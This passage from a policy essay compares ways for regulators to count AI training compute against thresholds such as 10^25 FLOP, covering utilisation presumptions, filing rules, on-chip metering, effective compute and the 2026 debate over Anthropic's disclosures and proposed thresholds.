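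In practice this would be a limit on chip-hours, set at 6.9 million for these accelerators. Like any peak-rated threshold, it would favour efficient operators. An operator at 55% utilisation could perform about 1.4 × 10^25 operations before crossing it, while one at 20% could perform only 5 × 10^24. If the default refers to the 16-bit peak, the threshold would also favour training in shorter number formats, which can allow more operations in the same hours.

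The design's advantage is that nobody gains by lying about utilisation, because the regulator never asks for it. Developers may instead be tempted to misreport chip-hours, but a cloud company often has its own records of those. Someone also has to keep the default up to date as chips and software change.

#### A presumption that the developer can rebut

Here the regulator assumes that the chips ran at their peak until the developer shows otherwise. All three runs start above 10^25. The developer then needs to prove only that utilisation was no higher than

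threshold ÷ peak-rated count,

which is 64% for the original run, 48% for the efficient one and 39% for the wasteful one. The original developer doesn't have to establish that its utilisation was exactly 40%, and a rough but honest measurement would do. The efficient developer can't honestly rebut the presumption, so the rule sorts all three correctly.

(The AI Act's own presumption, which a developer may contest under Article 52(2), concerns the risk from a model that has already passed the threshold. A peak-rated presumption would concern the count itself.)

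Putting the burden on the developer makes sense because it has the records and gains nothing by withholding them. Developers with poor records are the most likely to suffer. A research group that wastes 80% of its chips' capacity has an excellent case for exemption, but may not have measured its utilisation well enough to prove it. A developer whose software overstated utilisation threefold, as in the job that Pedersen and colleagues corrected, could lose an exemption it deserved.

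The developer of the efficient run has the strongest reason to cheat. If it claims 47% utilisation instead of 55%, its reported total falls to 9.7 × 10^24 and it avoids every duty that starts at the threshold. The true total is only 17% above the reported one, so the error would fall within the Commission's 30% margin, which is meant for honest estimates. The incentive weakens quickly as runs get larger. A developer with a true total of 5 × 10^25 at 40% utilisation would have to claim less than 8%, which would be hard to believe for pre-training.

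Requiring a second estimate makes the lie harder, since the developer would also have to understate the parameters or the tokens. A regulator with access to the model could count its parameters, so the developer would probably falsify the token count. Developers also tell investors and customers how efficient they are, and a company that claimed 55% in one place and 47% in another would have to explain the difference. Dean and Larsen make a similar point about the disclosures they propose, which they would eventually like to see in financial reports, where a false statement carries liability.

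A regulator could reduce the paperwork by presuming 60% utilisation instead of 100%. The original run would then come to 9.3 × 10^24 and need no rebuttal, while the other two runs would still be above the threshold. The 60% figure would need regular review, like the realistic maximum for clusters discussed earlier.

#### Capacity for filing, operations for duties

The third design copies the structure of the EU's emissions trading system. Suppose anyone with a cluster above 10^18 FLOP/s has to file a form. The 2,000-accelerator cluster has twice that capacity, so all three developers file, and only the efficient one has further duties. Filing takes the other two little work, since they can fill in the form from the datasheet and the number of chips.

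The design can miss runs on smaller clusters. A developer with 900 of the same accelerators would be below the filing limit, but in 300 days at 50% utilisation it could perform 1.2 × 10^25 operations. To prevent this, the regulator has to divide the training threshold by the longest time a run could take. Erben and colleagues cite a view that training runs are unlikely ever to exceed a year. A year has 31.5 million seconds, so the filing limit would have to be

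10^25 ÷ 31,536,000 s ≈ 3.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s,

or about 317 accelerators. A great many clusters of that size never train a large model, and the regulator would receive a form for each. Even this limit assumes that training has an end. Erben and colleagues expect that some developers may move to updating their models continuously, in which case a small cluster could pass any threshold eventually.

Under the two-stage design, filing doesn't create a presumption that the model is over the threshold. If the original developer files its form and reports 6.2 × 10^24 operations, it has no further duties unless the regulator can show that the number is wrong. Under a peak-rated presumption, the same developer would have to meet every requirement until it proved that its count was below the threshold. The two-stage design is therefore less demanding for developers, but also less effective against one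 that understates its count. The regulator would need the power to demand records, though it would know from the filings which developers to ask.

#### Both figures, with the format

The original developer would report a peak-rated count of 1.56 × 10^25 in dense 16-bit arithmetic and an achieved count of 6.2 × 10^24, from which anyone could calculate a utilisation of 40%. If the count used the 8-bit peak, which is twice as high, the same run would have a peak-rated count of 3.1 × 10^25 and a utilisation of 20%. A regulator who didn't know the format might take the low utilisation as a sign of a badly run job or a false claim.

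This is more a reporting format than a rule, because it doesn't determine which of the two numbers has to stay below 10^25. It works best as an addition to one of the other designs. After a few dozen reports, a regulator would know what utilisation to expect from a given chip and type of model. A claim of 15% where similar runs report 40% would justify an inspection. The efficient developer's false 47% would still look normal, so the reports would help the regulator choose which runs to audit but wouldn't replace audits.

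### Could the chips keep count?

All of these designs work around the lack of a trusted meter. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track floating-point operations, memory accesses and data sent between chips, according to Ansari. But engineers built them for debugging, and they are accessible through the chip's firmware, so they are the weakest option against an owner who wants to tamper with the count.

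Ansari describes two sturdier designs that exist only as proposals. One spreads thousands of small security circuits over the AI chip, each of which subtracts from an allowance as the chip calculates. Ten thousand of these circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100. The other puts a separate processor in a sealed enclosure, where it monitors everything that enters and leaves the AI chip. This processor would be easier to protect but would be a single point of failure, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down.

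Ansari rates on-chip metering as "requires R&D", meaning it is plausible but has no working prototype. According to an estimate cited in the survey, leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop it, and it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. If work had started when the survey appeared in April 2026, that point would come between late 2031 and 2034. For the near term, Ansari suggests adapting existing counters in countries where cloud companies cooperate with the regulator. For treaties between rival states, the aim would be hardware that reveals tampering, as in nuclear inspections, because no chip can be made completely tamper-proof.

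Even a perfect meter would count every operation the chip performed, including recomputation and failed experiments, which the European Commission leaves out. Someone would still have to assign the operations to a particular model. But metering would lower the ceiling considerably. If the original run had used full recomputation, the meters would have shown about 8.3 × 10^24 operations, a third more than the model required but still below 10^25. The developer could then have proved its exemption without revealing its parameters, tokens or MFU.

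## Effective compute: what both figures leave out

Even a perfect count of operations would not show how much a developer got out of them. Researchers keep finding better model designs, training methods and data, so 10^25 operations buy a more capable model in 2026 than they did in 2023. Effective compute adjusts for this. It is the training compute that an older method would have needed to produce an equally good model:

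effective compute = operations performed × efficiency gain over the older method.

If a new method reaches the same result with a third of the operations, a run of 10^25 FLOP achieves what used to take 3 × 10^25. The original run on 2,000 accelerators performed 6.2 × 10^24 operations. With the new method, its effective compute would be 1.9 × 10^25, more than the 1.56 × 10^25 the chips could have performed at their peak. An achieved count can never exceed the peak-rated count of the same run, but effective compute can, because it counts the operations an older method would have needed for the same result.

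The term is confusing because engineers also use "effective" for what a chip delivers in practice, which is achieved compute. Nvidia also uses it for ratings that count operations the chip skips because they involve zeros. In a legal text, "effective compute" could therefore mean a number well below the peak-rated count or well above it.

### Where the sixfold estimate comes from

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year. They began by putting 179 models on a single scale of ability, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. They then assumed that

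ability = k × ln(training compute) + b,

where k measures how much extra ability a developer gets from extra compute, and b measures the quality of the methods and data.

Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, which makes the two hard to separate. Ho and colleagues therefore estimated k within three families of Meta's Llama models, since the members of a family share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year. (They left out distilled models, which learn from a larger model and so benefit from compute that their own total doesn't include.) The yearly gain is then

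e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 5.9.

All of the estimates depend on k, which comes from only twelve models. The last column of the table shows each estimate applied to the EU's 2024 threshold.

| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly gain | 95% interval | Operations that match 10^25 after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 0.18 | 5× | 2–10× | 4.0 × 10^23 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4× | 1–10× | 6.3 × 10^23 |
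| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× | 7–50× | 2.5 × 10^22 |
| Average of the three | 0.168 | 6× | 1–50× (full range) | 2.8 × 10^23 |

Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no good reason to exclude it. They also tracked the models with the best methods instead of the most capable models, and estimated a gain of about ninefold a year, with a range of 3- to 40-fold.

If the estimate of sixfold efficiency gains a year is right, a year of better methods matters more than the choice between peak and achieved compute. That choice changes a count by a factor of about two to five, equivalent to five to eleven months of progress at this rate. The factor stays in roughly the same range from year to year, while efficiency gains multiply, reaching 36-fold after two years and 216-fold after three. At the lowest estimate of efficiency gains, though, methods haven't improved at all, so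 the choice between peak and achieved compute matters more.

A single yearly rate may also misdescribe the gains, because some methods help large runs more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A mixture of experts might cut the compute needed by a factor of only 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP but by a factor of 4 at 10^25. A regulator who measured the gain in small experiments would then put the effective compute of a 10^25 FLOP run at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 4 × 10^25. Ho and colleagues assumed that the gain is the same at every scale because they had too little data to test this.

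The rate may have changed in 2026 as well. In November OpenAI published the pre-training loss of 13 models, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Larger training runs can lower the loss too, so this doesn't measure efficiency alone. But a law that assumed a constant sixfold gain could become inaccurate within months.

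### Anthropic's figures for Claude

On December 4, 2026, Kaplan and McCandlish of Anthropic disclosed that most of the year's Claude models took less than 10^26 operations to train, and that many took considerably less. McCandlish said outsiders had generally overestimated the total.

In the LessWrong discussion *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) relays McCandlish's clarification that the figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning as well as pre-training. This makes the disclosure more informative, since reinforcement learning can take a large share of the total.

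It is less clear how Anthropic counted. The accounts by Radar Digital and 凤凰网 give no method, and Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of AI models and replied to backslashN, calls the unit "FLOPs of undeterminate nature". Anthropic may or may not have included recomputation or synthetic data generation. The most natural reading is that it counted operations performed. If it reported peak-rated counts, the achieved counts would be even lower. Either way, the models are under 10^26 in operations performed, which is what the American thresholds most likely count.

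Kaplan also says that a developer that put no limit on the speed of its own research might in the future be able to stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10^26 operations, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the post. In the same account, Kaplan describes compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need so much of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

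Anthropic's spending fits that description. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour and runs at 40% utilisation, a training run of 10^26 operations would take 70 million GPU-hours and cost $140 million, or 1.4% of that quarter's bill. Some of the rest pays for experiments that the company uses to find better methods. A count of one model's training operations normally leaves out those experiments, even though they are partly why the count is so low.

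### Why outside estimates can be far off

An outsider who knows only the size of a cluster has to guess the number format and the utilisation. Take 50,000 H100s running for 90 days:

| Number format | Assumed utilisation | Estimated training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 40% | 3.1 × 10^26 |
| 16-bit | 40% | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| 16-bit | 25% | 9.6 × 10^25 |

All three are reasonable guesses, and only the last is below 10^26.

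Nesov's estimate for Anthropic's Opus 4 models shows a less obvious way for utilisation to matter. Nesov had guessed 3 × 10^26 operations, partly by working backwards from the profit Anthropic makes when customers use a model. Price and profit margin suggest how much chip time each token takes. The assumed utilisation turns chip time into operations, and the operations per token give the number of active parameters. A higher assumed utilisation therefore implies a larger model. If developers also train larger models on proportionally more text, with r tokens for each active parameter, then

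training compute ≈ 6 × N × (r × N) = 6rN²,

where N is the number of active parameters. Since N rises with the assumed utilisation, an estimate of utilisation that is 1.5 times too high makes the training compute 2.25 times too high.

After the disclosure, Nesov changed several assumptions together: utilisation of about 40% instead of 60% to 70%, training in 16-bit instead of 8-bit numbers, and 60 tokens per parameter instead of 120. The model shrank from 650 billion active parameters to 450 billion, and the formula gives

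before: 6 × 120 × (6.5 × 10^11)² ≈ 3.0 × 10^26,

after: 6 × 60 × (4.5 × 10^11)² ≈ 7.3 × 10^25.

The smaller model and the lower token ratio each account for about half the reduction. But Nesov chose the new values to fit Anthropic's statement, and other combinations would fit it too. It remains unknown whether wrong assumptions about utilisation were the main reason outsiders overestimated Claude's training compute.

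Overestimates of this kind could also distort the sixfold figure. If a database overstates the compute of the newest models but not of older ones, gains from better methods will look like gains from compute. A threefold overstatement introduced over a single year would make an eighteenfold gain look like a sixfold one.

### The dispute over 10^25

Anthropic backed California's threshold of 10^26 as a starting point, then in June 2026 began to recommend 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish says an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, fell outside regulation because of the higher threshold. McCandlish also expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, 凤凰网 reports. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, so more of its models would fall between the two thresholds.

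By October a draft bill from Anthropic was circulating in Congress. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) quotes a company spokesperson as saying that the bill contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". According to the full headline, Anthropic wants the government to block a model only if it threatens more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, so exceeding 10^25 operations would not be enough.

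David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to the bill on X on October 17, saying that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On November 30 he added that rich companies could absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones, and that 10^25 is about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 operations behind leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

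Anthropic's disclosure, four days later, weakens the last point. Most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 operations and may not have exceeded 10^25. Other companies' largest models may well be near 10^27, and Nesov suspects Anthropic's largest used more than 10^26, but a model doesn't need 10^27 operations to be at the frontier.

Sacks has a stronger case about smaller companies. At the rent and utilisation assumed above, 10^25 operations cost about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford, and the price will fall as chips improve. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 by the end of 2028. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would only delay the problem. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (Epoch AI, 2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200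 by 2030. But one company can release many models, so we can't infer from these forecasts how many companies a law would cover.

McCandlish's point about Anthropic doesn't answer this objection, since a company that spends $10 billion a quarter can afford the paperwork. Counting at peak rates would make the burden heavier for start-ups with low utilisation. A second test based on company size would be a better answer, and the objection is much weaker if the law defines "large developer" by revenue or spending.

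Heim and Koessler pointed out in 2024 that better methods make it harder to choose the right threshold. These methods let developers reach a given ability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But they also let start-ups and universities reach that ability, so a lower threshold would burden many more of them.

### A threshold in effective compute

A law could set its threshold in effective compute instead. Suppose one developer trains a model with an old method and 1.2 × 10^25 operations, while another uses the new method from the first example and 8 × 10^24 operations. A threshold of 10^25 operations covers only the first model, even though the second is more capable, with an effective compute of 2.4 × 10^25. A threshold of 2 × 10^25 in effective compute would cover only the more capable model.

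Heim and Koessler examined this idea in their 2024 paper. It wasn't new, since they cite Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as companies that could use effective compute to decide when to run safety tests. They recommended against using it in regulation, mainly because there was no agreed way to measure it.

Any multiplier needs a baseline. A regulator would have to name a reference model or method and, since some gains depend on scale, the size of run at which to make the comparison. It would also have to choose a measure of performance, and the choice can change the result completely. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 have almost the same pre-training loss, 0.904 on OpenAI's data, according to 机器之心. Measured by loss, their effective compute is about equal. On the ability scale of Ho and colleagues, GPT-4o scores 1.77 and o1 scores 2.28. With their average k, the difference is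 worth a factor of

e^((2.28 − 1.77) ÷ 0.168) ≈ 21.

The two measures rank another pair of OpenAI models in opposite order. GPT-4.5 has a better loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902), but o3 scores higher on benchmarks, and the same formula gives it 12 times the effective compute. Much of the difference comes from reinforcement learning, which happens after pre-training and so doesn't affect pre-training loss. Both o1 and o3 also work through a problem at length before they answer, so some of their advantage comes from computation done when the model is used. The regulator would have to decide whether to count this.

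Effective compute measured by loss is loss in different units. A lower loss always corresponds to more compute under the baseline method, so a limit on one is a limit on the other. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on pre-training loss, and the debate this started therefore applies to effective compute too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the commenter Tenobrus, who considers loss a much better guide than compute alone because so much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency.

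Others worry that developers could manipulate it. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, describe a model that never produces the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite on any text containing a Z, because it gives that letter zero probability. An auditor would easily spot this trick, but subtler ones exist, and it may be unclear whether an unusual training objective is a trick or a genuine choice. Larsen, Lifland and Westover still favour a limit on loss, provided a competent third party judges compliance. They think such a party could easily build a shared dataset for the comparison. A shared dataset would solve part of the baseline problem.

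Kaplan is more sceptical of loss as a limit. A company can make its pre-training loss look worse with almost no harm to its business, for example by changing how it ends pre-training, because customers don't pay for a low loss. Making a model do worse on a broad set of benchmarks would hurt the company more, since it would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results. Kaplan would therefore use loss alongside benchmark indices, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measurements of how much AI is speeding up research.

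Heim and Koessler had hoped for a standard basket of benchmarks that would measure AI performance the way GDP per capita measures economies. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the method of Ho and colleagues, comes fairly close. But a law that requires notice before or during training needs a number the developer can calculate in advance. Developers can't run the benchmarks until the model exists, and forecasts of the results are unreliable. Verification is also harder, because an outsider would have to check the efficiency gain as well as the number of operations.

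Effective compute is more practical as a guide to when to change a threshold that counts operations. Article 51(3) of the AI Act already allows this, since it has the European Commission amend the Act's thresholds in response to algorithmic improvements. Heim and Koessler treat the rate of efficiency gain as an upper limit on how fast a threshold should fall, because society may meanwhile become better at managing a given level of ability. Following the sixfold estimate in full for two years would have lowered the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP. That is less than three times the 10^23 FLOP at which the Commission begins to treat a model as general-purpose, so the Act would presume that most general-purpose models pose a systemic risk.
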